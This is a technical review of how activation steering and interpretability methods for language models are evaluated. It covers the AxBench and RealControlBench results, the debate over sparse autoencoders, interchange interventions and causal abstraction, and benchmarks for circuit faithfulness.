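Someone who steers a customer-service bot towards politeness doesn't need to know whether the vector changes a state that the model computes from or just makes polite wording more likely. They need to know how the bot will behave with the vector in place. A test of control should therefore report:

- how much the behaviour changes in the text the model writes, and how much this varies between inputs
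- how the change depends on the strength of the intervention
- how much the intervention harms fluency and other abilities, such as answering factual questions
- which other behaviours it changes
- how well it works on inputs unlike those used to build and tune it
- what it costs in data, computing power and access to the model
- how well prompting and fine-tuning do on the same test

The list does not include whether researchers can explain how an intervention works. Two interventions that give the same results on every point are equally good for control, even if researchers can explain only one of them. An explanation may help someone design a better intervention or guess where it will fail, but any such benefit should show up in the results. An explanation also can't make up for bad results, so knowing why a bot keeps changing the subject doesn't make the bot more useful to a customer.

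### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that many later studies of steering use. It drew sets of 500 concepts from lists of short descriptions of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, and tested whether each method could make a model include a given concept in its answers. The tests covered two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The methods could learn from 144 example texts per concept, half of which expressed the concept.

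In the steering test, the model answers ten ordinary instructions per concept while a researcher intervenes on it. Another language model then gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept (C), how well it relates to the instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F), or 0 if any of the three is 0.

Suppose a steered model is asked for a soup recipe and writes a fluent paragraph about the Golden Gate Bridge instead. It gets 2 for the concept, 2 for fluency and 0 for the instruction, so its overall score, the harmonic mean, is 0. An answer that gets 2, 1 and 1 scores 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.2. The ordinary average is 1.33 in both cases, so it would not distinguish the useless answer from the mediocre one.

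Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the one that scored best on five of the instructions and reported its score on the other five. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote a prompt telling Gemma to include the concept. The table gives the main methods' average scores across the four combinations of model and layer, and their AUCs on a separate test of detecting the concept in a text.

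| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning that acts on activations) | 0.741 | not tested |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | 0.676 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 (one vector trained to detect and steer) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature with the matching description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
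| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting scored highest, and SAEs scored far lower. The lowest score above 0 is 1, for an answer that gets 1 on all three scales, so an average of 0.165 means at least 83% of the answers scored 0.

The table also shows the detection–steering gap on a large scale. Probes were among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering. Choosing SAE features by how well they detected the concept greatly improved detection but did not improve steering.

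For every method, stronger steering made the answers less relevant to the instruction. A single score at the best strength doesn't show this, so researchers should report scores at every strength they tested.

### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

Wu and colleagues concede that the SAEs did poorly partly because their features were poorly described. An automatic procedure wrote the descriptions, which tended to cover particular words rather than broader ideas. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) makes a related criticism of the benchmark, that its concepts are often very narrow and its instructions were not designed to test them.

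In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, published a partial rebuttal, subtitled "Actually, Sparse Autoencoders *can* outperform simple baselines." They changed several things:

- They labelled features with the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", by finding the features whose activity best matched each tag.
- They kept only features that passed a test of their effect on the output, and then only the 50 best matches per forum.
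- They fixed the chosen feature at a high value, whereas AxBench added its direction to the activations.
- They used sparser SAEs and different layers of Gemma-2-9B.

They also chose a separate strength for each feature. They describe this as a departure from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues report choosing the strength separately for each concept in AxBench too.

With these changes, SAE steering scored about as well on several forums as LoRA had in AxBench, but still below prompting. The gap with prompting nearly closed on the concept scale alone, so most of the remaining difference was in relevance and fluency. A random sample of 100 features with their original descriptions did about as badly as in AxBench, which suggests that the improvement didn't come from incidental differences in the setup.

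The comparison with LoRA is weak, though, because LoRA was scored on AxBench's concepts and the SAEs on the new ones. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, which Jørgensen and Hansen suggest are simpler and so easier for the model to understand, and LoRA might have improved too. Its scores vary with the test conditions. On Gemma-2-2B, LoRA scored at most 0.641 in AxBench but 0.914 in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), which used shorter answers and different instructions and warns against comparing its scores with AxBench's.

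The two studies also answer different questions. In AxBench, someone names a concept and the method has to produce it. Jørgensen and Hansen searched a dictionary of about 131,000 features for some that steer well and have a clear label. They found some, but these don't help a person whose concept isn't among them. If we accept comparisons across different concepts, the subtitle is true of the weaker baselines, such as difference in means, but it isn't true of prompting, which is one of the simplest baselines.

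Jørgensen and Hansen remark that the prompting baseline can seem unfair because developers train these models to follow instructions. That advantage would matter if we were comparing theories of the model, but for control it is a reason to use prompts. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe feature steering as controlled damage that is more useful for research than for products.

SAEs work better for steering when researchers optimise the features for their effect on the output. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) steered answers towards six kinds of thinking used in education, from remembering to creating. Optimising sparse features gave the best AxBench-style score on five of the six, but the lead over optimising ordinary activations was sometimes tiny (1.399 against 1.389 for "evaluate").

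### When steering beats prompting

Some newer methods have outscored prompting on AxBench. Heyman and Vandeputte trained a method to imitate a prompt's effect on activations. Applied at every layer, it scored 0.871 on the smaller model and 1.120 on the larger one, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. The gain came from expressing the concept more strongly, but on the smaller model the answers also became noticeably less relevant.

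AxBench measures no side effects beyond relevance and fluency. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds tests of language understanding, factual knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks, and compares 23 methods on the same two Gemma models. It averages eleven kinds of damage into one figure. No activation steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting without also doing more damage. The average weights all eleven equally, so someone who cares only about mathematics might rank the methods differently.

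Yang and colleagues also tested how well methods trained on English examples worked in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows some of their results for the smaller model. Each figure is a change on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with the unsteered model in the same language.

| Method | Concept gained: English / other | Relevance lost: English / other | Fluency lost: English / other |
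|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08 / 1.12 | 0.30 / 0.47 | 0.03 / 0.06 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte's method | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.32 / 0.56 | 0.21 / 0.40 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |

Difference in means worked just as well on the concept in the other languages, but it did more than twice as much damage to relevance and fluency there. A researcher who measured only the concept would have missed this damage. Tests on new inputs should therefore measure side effects again, as well as the intended effect.

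The methods also differ in what they require. Difference in means achieved much of its full effect with a few examples, while Heyman and Vandeputte's method and LoRA needed more. Prompting requires no training and no access to the model's internals, although the prompt takes up space in the model's input. Training SAEs takes a lot of compute, and nobody can be sure in advance that the dictionary will contain the feature they want.

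### Inputs that go the wrong way

A steering vector's average effect can hide many failures. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, steered two chat models on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about traits and opinions. For each question, they applied a difference-in-means vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded how much higher the answer showing the trait scored than the other answer. They fitted a line to these differences and used its slope to measure steerability. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the trait on that question.

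Suppose the slope is 3 for sixty questions and −1 for the other forty. The average of 1.4 looks like a success, but the vector backfires on 40% of the questions. In several of the datasets, the vector backfired on almost half of the questions.

Part of the variation came from the format. In some datasets, the vector worked better when the answer showing the trait was labelled "B", and in others when it was labelled "A". This happened even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels in the examples used to compute the vectors.

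They also computed vectors under one prompt and used them under another prompt that asked for more or less of the trait. Most vectors still worked, though less well on average, and some failed after reasonable changes to the prompt. The vectors transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a drawback because people usually want steering to produce behaviour the model doesn't already show.

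Two years later, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* again found that the effects of steering differed greatly between inputs and were sometimes reversed. Vectors computed from seven kinds of prompt pointed in quite different directions, but their effects were highly correlated, so rewording the training prompts is unlikely to help when a behaviour is hard to steer. A test of control should report the share of inputs on which steering has the reverse effect, alongside the average effect.

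### Effects on other behaviours

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), an early study of side effects in a commercial model, tested 29 SAE features related to social bias and politics in Claude 3 Sonnet. Accuracy on a broad knowledge test held up fairly well at steering strengths between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range.

Even within the range, features had effects that their labels didn't suggest. Raising a feature that responds to discussions of gender bias increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion changed the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature specifically about immigration changed it by only 3.9%. Some side effects were welcome, as when a feature for considering multiple perspectives reduced several kinds of bias without lowering accuracy on the bias test. In a small preliminary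 comparison, prompts had side effects similar to those of steering, so researchers should measure side effects for the baseline too.

Steering can cause damage unrelated to the concept being steered. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), amplifying a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini made the model refuse safe requests and do worse on tests of facts and reasoning. Steering with an unrelated feature caused a similar drop on those tests, so the drop probably came from disturbing the activations, not from anything specific to refusal. By contrast, Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes improved unrelated abilities. Reversing the vector removed or reversed the gain, which suggests that the vector's direction mattered. Researchers need controls like these to tell whether a side effect depends on the steering direction or comes from disturbing the activations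 in general.

The most important side effects may be on behaviours close to the target. Goyal and Daumé propose three checks, which they illustrate with a vector meant to stop a model from refusing harmless requests. First, the model should keep its fluency and unrelated abilities. Second, it should keep related behaviours that the developer wants, such as refusing harmful requests. Third, it should keep those related behaviours when the inputs change. A vector that passes the first check could still fail the other two, for instance by making the model easier to jailbreak.

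Even a score that shows the intended effect can be misleading. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* steered models away from social stereotypes. This suppressed stereotyped outputs in models without fine-tuning, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotypes. The overall scores did not reflect this difference.

Perplexity can be a misleading measure of fluency. Strong steering often makes a model repeat itself, and repetitive text such as "yoga yoga yoga" can have low perplexity because each next word is easy to predict. Researchers can avoid this problem by having a judge read the text or by counting grammatical errors.

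### Tasks closer to real use

Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RealControlBench*, tested steering on tasks where the model also has to get something done. They compared prompting with difference in means, SAE features, probes and other fairly simple methods in three models. There were five groups of tasks:

- Following a format. The model had to write in lowercase, use a single sentence, avoid commas, end with a question, or end with "Hope this helps!" The researchers computed vectors from questions with and without the instruction, then steered the model on new questions without it.
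- Using tools. The model had to decide whether to call a tool, ask for missing information or decline because no suitable tool was available. Follow-up success also required a correct call once the user had supplied what was missing. A harder version involved conversations of several turns.
- Solving maths problems.
- Reasoning more briefly without losing accuracy.
- Judging whether an agent's next command was safe, given what it had already done.

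| Task (%) | Qwen3-8B: prompting / best steering | Llama-3.1-8B: prompting / best steering | Gemma-2-9B: prompting / best steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format followed | 95.6 / 39.3 | 90.9 / 28.0 | 89.9 / 34.0 |
| Tool use, follow-up success | 24.5 / 18.3 | 20.8 / 4.0 | 45.3 / 26.5 |
| Tool use over several turns | 9.5 / 10.5 | 4.7 / 7.0 | 1.0 / 1.2 |
| Maths problems solved | 79.3 / 84.3 | 52.1 / 51.8 | 47.9 / 51.1 |
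| Reduction in reasoning length | 41.5 / 3.2 | 29.6 / 22.8 | 38.4 / 2.3 |
| Safety judgements correct | 46.9 / 48.3 | 51.1 / 46.1 | 48.9 / 51.1 |

The table favours steering, because each entry is the best of five or six methods, chosen after the results were known. Even so, prompting did far better on format, and no steering method ever produced the fixed ending. Perhaps a constant push can shift the style of a whole answer but is badly suited to placing an exact sentence at its end.

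Looking at only one measure could give the wrong impression. In Qwen, one method beat prompting on the initial decision about tools, by 42.0% to 40.5%, but its follow-up success rate was 16.3%, compared with 24.5% for prompting. In Llama, the method that shortened reasoning by 22.8% also cut accuracy from 50.6% to 33.8%. Prompting shortened reasoning more and kept accuracy at 47.2%.

Steering had a small advantage in multi-turn tool use and in some of the maths and safety tests, but the absolute results were often poor. Gains on the main maths test didn't reliably carry over to two maths competitions. Some of the large percentage changes in the competition results reflect only a few problems. Qwen's rise from 10.0% to 26.7%, for example, was a rise from 3 to 8 problems out of 30.

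These results leave out the best steering methods. In a similar test of format instructions on Gemma-2-9B, Heyman and Vandeputte's method reached 71.3% accuracy without an instruction in the prompt. Prompting reached 85.7%, with about equally coherent text. Combining a single-layer version of the method with the prompt raised accuracy to 93.1% with almost no loss of coherence. Steering may be worth using even where prompting alone works better, so benchmarks should also test the two together.

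### Does successful intervention confirm an explanation?

All these benchmarks judge steering as a means of control. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) also uses intervention to judge explanations. The paper argues that intervention is a fundamental goal of interpretability, because people usually want to understand models in order to control them, and because an explanation that makes no difference to the output may only mislead researchers.

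They compared SAEs, probes, the logit lens and the tuned lens, which is a logit lens with a trained adjustment. They treated each as a way to turn an activation into readings for human-readable features such as "yoga". A researcher can then change one reading, convert the readings back into an activation and let the model continue. They propose two measures:

- The intervention success rate is how often the model's text contains the intended topic. They use it to test whether the explanation is correct.
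- The coherence–intervention tradeoff is how much coherence the text loses as the success rate rises. They use it to test whether the method is useful.

The experiments tested steering towards ten simple topics, including coffee, chess and San Francisco, on 210 open-ended prompts in four models. The two lenses did best among the interpretability methods, with success rates of about 0.5 and 0.6 while coherence stayed close to normal. The probes had classified every training and test sentence correctly but steered poorly. All the methods did worse than prompting the model to talk about the topic. On three harder targets (religious language, gendered language and French), prompting was generally best again, and no other method worked consistently.

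Bhalla and colleagues are right that intervention is a goal in itself and that researchers should measure it. A failed intervention can also expose a wrong label. One SAE feature labelled "references to coffee" sometimes turned out to be about beans, and amplifying it didn't reliably produce references to coffee. But a failed intervention doesn't always count against a label, because a feature can respond to a word without making the model write it.

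Success is weaker evidence than they suggest. For SAEs and the lenses, they replace the reading for yoga with a multiple of the largest reading. Leaving out a constant, the new activation is

x′ = (sum of zⱼdⱼ over all other features) + α · max(z) · d_yoga.

Here zⱼ is the reading for feature j and dⱼ is the direction the method assigns to it. The original reading for yoga appears in the formula only if it was the largest. Suppose the lens wrongly gave yoga a high reading, but not the highest, in a sentence about tax law. The researcher would overwrite that reading, and the model would talk about yoga just as it would if the reading had been correct. The success rate therefore tests whether pushing along d_yoga makes the model talk about yoga, and gives no evidence that the method reads ordinary activations correctly.

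The lenses also have a built-in advantage because they take their directions from the matrix that turns activations into word scores. It isn't surprising, then, that pushing along the direction for "yoga" makes that word more likely.

Bhalla and colleagues also found that the SAE edits were nearly perpendicular to the lens edits, even when both succeeded. They suggest that SAEs mostly capture words the model has already processed, while the lenses capture the word it is about to output. Both methods could be describing the model accurately, but the success rate doesn't show whether they are. Prompting succeeded most often, and it doesn't explain the model's internals.

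## How to judge understanding

A good account of how a model works predicts the result of an experiment before anyone runs it, and its prediction differs from those of rival accounts. The prediction has to come first because people can usually adjust an account to fit a result they already know. It has to differ because a result that every account predicts gives no reason to prefer any of them.

Bayes' theorem shows how much a result should change our minds. For two accounts, A and B,

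new odds of A against B = old odds × P(result if A is true) / P(result if B is true).

Suppose explanation A is that the vector v raises a politeness variable in the model, and explanation B is that v only makes the model use titles such as "Dr". Under either explanation, adding v will probably make a letter more polite. If the probability is 0.9 under both, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a successful experiment doesn't change the odds of A against B. A text message is a better test because titles don't come up there. If the probability of a more polite message is 0.8 under A and 0.2 under B, success multiplies the odds of A against B by four.

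When a researcher has selected a vector because it steers well, nearly every account of the vector predicts a high steering score, so the score usually gives little reason to prefer one account over another. Steering can still test an account if the researcher uses the account to make a risky prediction, for instance that the vector will stop working after a particular layer. Correctly predicting a failure supports the account as much as correctly predicting a success.

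### Swapping a value between two inputs

An interchange intervention is a form of activation patching that tests a hypothesis about a model's intermediate values. Suppose a network adds three numbers, a + b + c, and a researcher thinks it adds the first two, stores the result and then adds the third. Written as an algorithm, the hypothesis is

S = a + b

answer = S + c.

The researcher also has to propose where the network stores S, such as a particular set of directions in the residual stream after layer 10. The test has five steps:

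1. Choose a base input, say 3 + 5 + 4, and a source input, say 6 + 1 + 9.
2. Work out what the algorithm would answer on the base input if S had its value from the source input. The source gives S = 7, so the answer should be 7 + 4 = 11.
3. Run the network on the source input and record the activation at the proposed location.
4. Run the network on the base input, put the recorded activation in that location, and let the later layers compute as usual.
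5. Compare the network's answer with 11.

The network normally answers 12 on the base input and 16 on the source input, so 11 would be a surprising answer without the hypothesis. Other hypotheses about the location predict other answers:

| What the location holds | Predicted answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| a + b | 7 + 4 = 11 |
| b + c | 3 + 10 = 13 |
| Only a | 6 + 5 + 4 = 15 |
| Only b | 3 + 1 + 4 = 8 |
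| Only c | 3 + 5 + 9 = 17 |
| The finished answer | 16 |
| Nothing that later layers use | 12 |

The choice of source input matters because, with 6 + 1 + 7, the result would be 11 whether the network stored a + b or b + c.

The table leaves out one rival explanation because it also predicts 11. The location might hold a and b separately, with later layers adding all three numbers. To test this, the researcher can use a source input with the same a + b as the base, such as 6 + 2 + 9. If the location holds only the sum, swapping any part of its contents should leave the answer at 12. If it holds a separately, swapping only a should give 6 + 5 + 4 = 15.

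An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the algorithm's variables have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the network. The algorithm can leave out almost everything the network does, as long as the effects match. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which develops the theory, presents it as a common language for interpretability and warns against "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's internal workings.

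Researchers usually test a sample of input pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = number of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer / number of swaps tested.

If the network gives the predicted sum after 850 of 1,000 swaps, the IIA is 85%. To interpret this score, we need to know what a location with no influence on the answer would score. With random digits from 0 to 9, a + b is the same in both inputs for 6.7% of pairs. The algorithm predicts no change for these pairs, so such a location would score 6.7%. For a variable with two equally common values, it would score 50%. An IIA of 60% is therefore impressive for a running total but weak for a yes-or-no variable.

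### A map that can fit any algorithm

A network may spread a variable over many coordinates, so researchers use an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites an activation as a new list of numbers, some of which represent the variable. They swap those numbers and convert the list back into an activation. Distributed alignment search, which Makelov and colleagues used to find directions for patching, trains a linear map so that the swaps produce the predicted answers. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear.

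Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a limit on the map, the test is trivial. For any algorithm that solves the task and any network, some map gives a perfect IIA, provided that:

- someone could list the possible inputs one by one, as is true of texts
- every layer's activation contains enough information to identify the input
- at every layer, there is some activation that would produce any given output
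- the order of the algorithm's steps can be matched to the order of the network's layers
- the network solves the task.

The addition example shows roughly why. Suppose the network computes a + b first, but a researcher believes it computes b + c. The activation for 3 + 5 + 4 identifies the input, so a complicated enough map can work out 5 + 4 from it and output 9 as one of its numbers. The researcher replaces the 9 with 10, taken from 6 + 1 + 9. The map then only has to convert the new list into some activation that makes the network answer 3 + 10 = 13, and such an activation exists. The test seems to confirm that the network stores b + c, even though the map did that addition.

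Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. In one task, a small network classified two pairs of inputs as alike if the inputs were equal within both pairs or unequal within both. With linear maps, the IIA for two plausible algorithms dropped sharply in the third layer, which could suggest that the network no longer held the variables there. But with non-linear maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps reached an IIA of over 80% even on networks with random weights, where guessing gives about 50%.

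They repeated the experiment with Pythia language models on sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John, which should end with the name that isn't repeated. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the repeated name came first or second. Non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% on randomly initialised models, which can't do the task.

Interchange interventions can still be useful despite these results. The theorem shows that a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples or that a learned map would work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the IIA on the test sentences was low. A map that works only for familiar names doesn't predict how the model handles names in general. However, the maps did work on new sentences with familiar names, so testing on randomly held-out examples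 isn't strict enough. The test inputs need to differ from the training inputs in a way that keeps memorisation from helping.

Researchers can also restrict themselves to linear maps. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the IIA of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own performance during training, as we would hope. But this restriction assumes that the model stores the variable linearly, which isn't true of every concept. The IIA of linear maps also sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so even linear maps may learn part of the task.

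One compromise is to report how the IIA changes as the map becomes more complex. As Pythia trained, progressively simpler non-linear maps reached a perfect IIA, which suggests that training was making the variable easier to extract. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much accuracy justifies how much complexity, which is the dilemma in their title. At a minimum, researchers should fit the same kind of map to an untrained network. If it does equally well there, the score is not evidence of anything the model has learned.

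### Good descriptions of untrained networks

The same comparison exposes a problem with judging sparse autoencoder features by how well automatic descriptions predict their activity, as Wang and colleagues did. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of five versions of each model:

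- the ordinary trained model
- the model with its initial weights, before any training
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size
- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place
- a control in which the trained model received a new random embedding every time a token occurred, so that no word had a consistent representation.

Llama-3.1-70B described 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder. It then read texts with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether those tokens had activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The scores distinguished trained from random networks better in smaller models, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in a one-layer transformer.

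The descriptions of features in the random networks weren't necessarily wrong. Even in an untrained model, the word "papers" has the same embedding each time it occurs, so the random layers tend to turn it into similar activations. A sparse autoencoder can then find a feature for "papers", and a description that mentions the word will predict the feature's activity well. Another feature, from layer 12 of an untrained model, was active on the word "trainers" regardless of its meaning, in texts about tennis coaches, training equipment and Asics shoes.

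Heap and colleagues counted how many different tokens activated each feature. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while in the random networks most features responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. They conclude that a high average score doesn't show that sparse autoencoders have found anything of interest in trained models, not that the autoencoders find nothing.

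### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even perfect scores can leave many explanations standing. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed this with networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to do this with simpler logical operations:

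| Inputs p, q | p OR q | p AND q | First, but not second | p AND NOT q | q AND NOT p | Either one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth and seventh columns both give XOR, but their intermediate values differ. An account of the network should therefore specify which intermediate values the network computes and where.

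The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues listed every circuit, meaning a subset of the neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output. They ran each circuit on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these 85, they looked for ways to interpret the neurons as logical operations that fitted their activations. They found 535.8 interpretations per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in total.

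They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for places that might hold each algorithm's intermediate values. They found 159 placements with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, including some for each algorithm. So the interchange test didn't single out an algorithm or a location.

Larger networks had more explanations. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced these numbers but still left multiple explanations. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

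Some of these explanations may be more compatible than they appear. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different places as two conflicting explanations, but a network could store a value twice. Running a circuit on its own shows only that it can compute XOR, not that the full network relies on it, so removal tests might eliminate many of the 85 circuits. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, so few experiments could separate the explanations. A language model allows more experiments because it accepts far more inputs, but it also has far more possible circuits.

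Méloux and colleagues suggest that the lack of a unique explanation may not matter to people who only want to predict or manipulate behaviour. It does matter for a claim about which algorithm a network uses. Choosing the smallest circuit isn't a good solution, because an account that involves more neurons may still be true. The researcher should look for an experiment for which the remaining accounts predict different results or, failing that, claim only what they have in common.

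### Benchmarks for explanations

Researchers can check an explanation directly if they have built the mechanism into the network themselves. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), includes one such network alongside four ordinary language models. It has separate tests for finding circuits and for finding variables.

The usual measure of a circuit is its faithfulness. The researcher replaces activations outside the circuit with activations from a different input, then measures how strongly the model still prefers the right answer to the alternative:

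faithfulness = (preference with the circuit − preference with nothing intact) / (preference of the full model − preference with nothing intact).

If the preference is 3 in the full model, −1 with nothing intact and 2 with only the circuit intact, the faithfulness is 3/4. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes and calculate how far the curve is from 1, so a distance of 0 is best. For the network with the built-in circuit, they can instead use AUC to measure how well a method separates the true circuit's connections from the rest.

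| Method | Distance from full faithfulness, GPT-2 (lower is better) | AUC for the built-in circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of connections | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Patching each connection in turn | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Best approximation to patching for the built-in circuit | 0.03 | 0.81 |

The two patching methods look equally good on GPT-2, but only one recovered the circuit built into a different network. This shows why good results on a model with an unknown mechanism aren't enough to validate a method. The comparison doesn't directly test whether faithfulness is misleading, because the networks differ and the researchers used fewer examples for the slower method.

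Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested faithfulness more directly. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits from ten networks with known mechanisms and from ordinary language models performing four tasks. For each pair, they checked whether the circuit with the higher faithfulness score also matched the full model's answers more often on new prompts. Among circuits that four automatic methods found in the language models, the higher-scoring circuit matched the full model less often in 13.2–24.4% of pairs.

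The choice of replacement activations can strongly affect which circuit scores better. In one network with a known mechanism, Geng and colleagues compared the true circuit with altered versions of it. When they replaced the excluded signals with zeros, the score favoured the worse circuit in 71.7% of comparisons, and those circuits matched the network's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. When they used activations from other prompts, the score favoured the worse circuit in 1.1% of comparisons, and the average difference was 0.07 percentage points. They explain that replacing signals in the rest of the network changes the circuit's inputs, so a circuit can score well because it handles unusual inputs. Restoring some of the original signals reversed 96 of 100 wrong choices they had selected for this test.

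Their standard for the better circuit is also imperfect, because it relies on replacing everything outside the circuit and measuring agreement with the full model. The faithfulness score uses the probabilities of all possible outputs, whereas agreement depends only on the final answer, so the two measures should sometimes give different results. The large losses are harder to explain this way, especially where the true circuit was available.

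The benchmark's other test uses interchange interventions to find variables. In multiple-choice questions, for example, a model might work out the position of the right answer and then retrieve its letter. Suppose the base question has options A to D, and the fourth, D, is right. The source question labels its options K, P, S and W, and the second, P, is right. Swapping in a location's value from the source question should make the model answer B if the location holds the position, and P if it holds the letter. With distributed alignment search, swaps at the best layer produced the predicted answer in 91–100% of cases for the position and 95–100% for the letter, across three models. This is good evidence for both variables because the two predictions differ.

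For the position, selected sparse autoencoder features reached 65% in both models tested, compared with 84% and 73% for selected coordinates of the original activations. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the features were no better than ordinary coordinates for finding known variables.

The researchers had less success with the "carry the one" step in addition. For 17 + 25, the ones digits add up to 12, so there is a 1 to carry. Replacing that 1 with the 0 carried in 30 + 47 should change the answer from 42 to 32. The best IIA was 65% in Llama-3.1-8B, which the researchers describe as faint signs of success, and 44% in Gemma-2-2B, which they describe as chance level. They suggest that the models may not use a carry variable or may represent it non-linearly.

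According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), non-linear methods substantially improved results for finding variables in a later competition based on the benchmark. Given Sutter and colleagues' theorem, the methods may have found variables that linear maps missed, or the non-linear maps may have done more of the computation themselves. For sentences like the one about Mary and John, the benchmark's private test uses new names to guard against memorised ones. For the other tasks, results on untrained networks would help distinguish these possibilities.

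The benchmark's tests for variables also leave out every case where the model answers one of the inputs wrongly. A high score therefore doesn't show that an account can predict the model's mistakes, which may be what people most want to know about. Networks with built-in mechanisms have a different limitation, since ordinary training may produce much less tidy mechanisms. A method that works on these networks may therefore still fail on an ordinary model, though a method that fails on them is hard to trust elsewhere.

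### Matching claims to evidence

The table below pairs five claims about politeness with the evidence each one needs.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Main alternative to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| **Readable:** activations contain information about politeness | A probe predicts politeness in new kinds of text, and does better than the same probe on an untrained network | The probe detects something that usually accompanies politeness, such as formality |
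| **Steerable:** adding v makes replies more polite | Replies to new prompts become more polite than with random vectors of the same length, at a stated cost to other abilities | The result reflects settings chosen on the test prompts, or damage to the text that the judge mistakes for politeness |
| **Relied on:** the model normally uses the direction | Holding the direction at a neutral value weakens the usual effect of a courteous request by a substantial share, and doing the same with random directions doesn't | The deletion disrupts the model in general |
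| **Used as a state:** later steps compute from a politeness value | Swapping the value between inputs gives the results predicted in advance, including when the next instruction changes, with a simple map that also works on new kinds of input | The edit favours one particular output, or the map does the computation |
| **Fully explained:** the account describes how the model arrives at a polite or impolite reply | Swaps of every variable in the account give the predicted results, what the account leaves out makes little difference, and a person can use the account to predict new cases, including mistakes, without running the model | A different account makes the same predictions in every experiment so far |

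## Which goal should research pursue?

Fully explaining a model's behaviour takes far more evidence than showing that an intervention works, so researchers disagree about whether to keep aiming for full explanations. Some would judge interpretability by the practical problems it solves. Others expect deep understanding to matter more in the long run, while sceptics doubt that anyone can achieve it.

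### Usefulness first

The best-known argument for pursuing usefulness is Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025. The company's interpretability team had aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, but was disappointed by the progress. It now works on problems it expects to matter for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. It uses whatever methods solve those problems. The team thinks AGI could plausibly arrive within two to five years, though it would want quick feedback on its research even if AGI were 20 years away.

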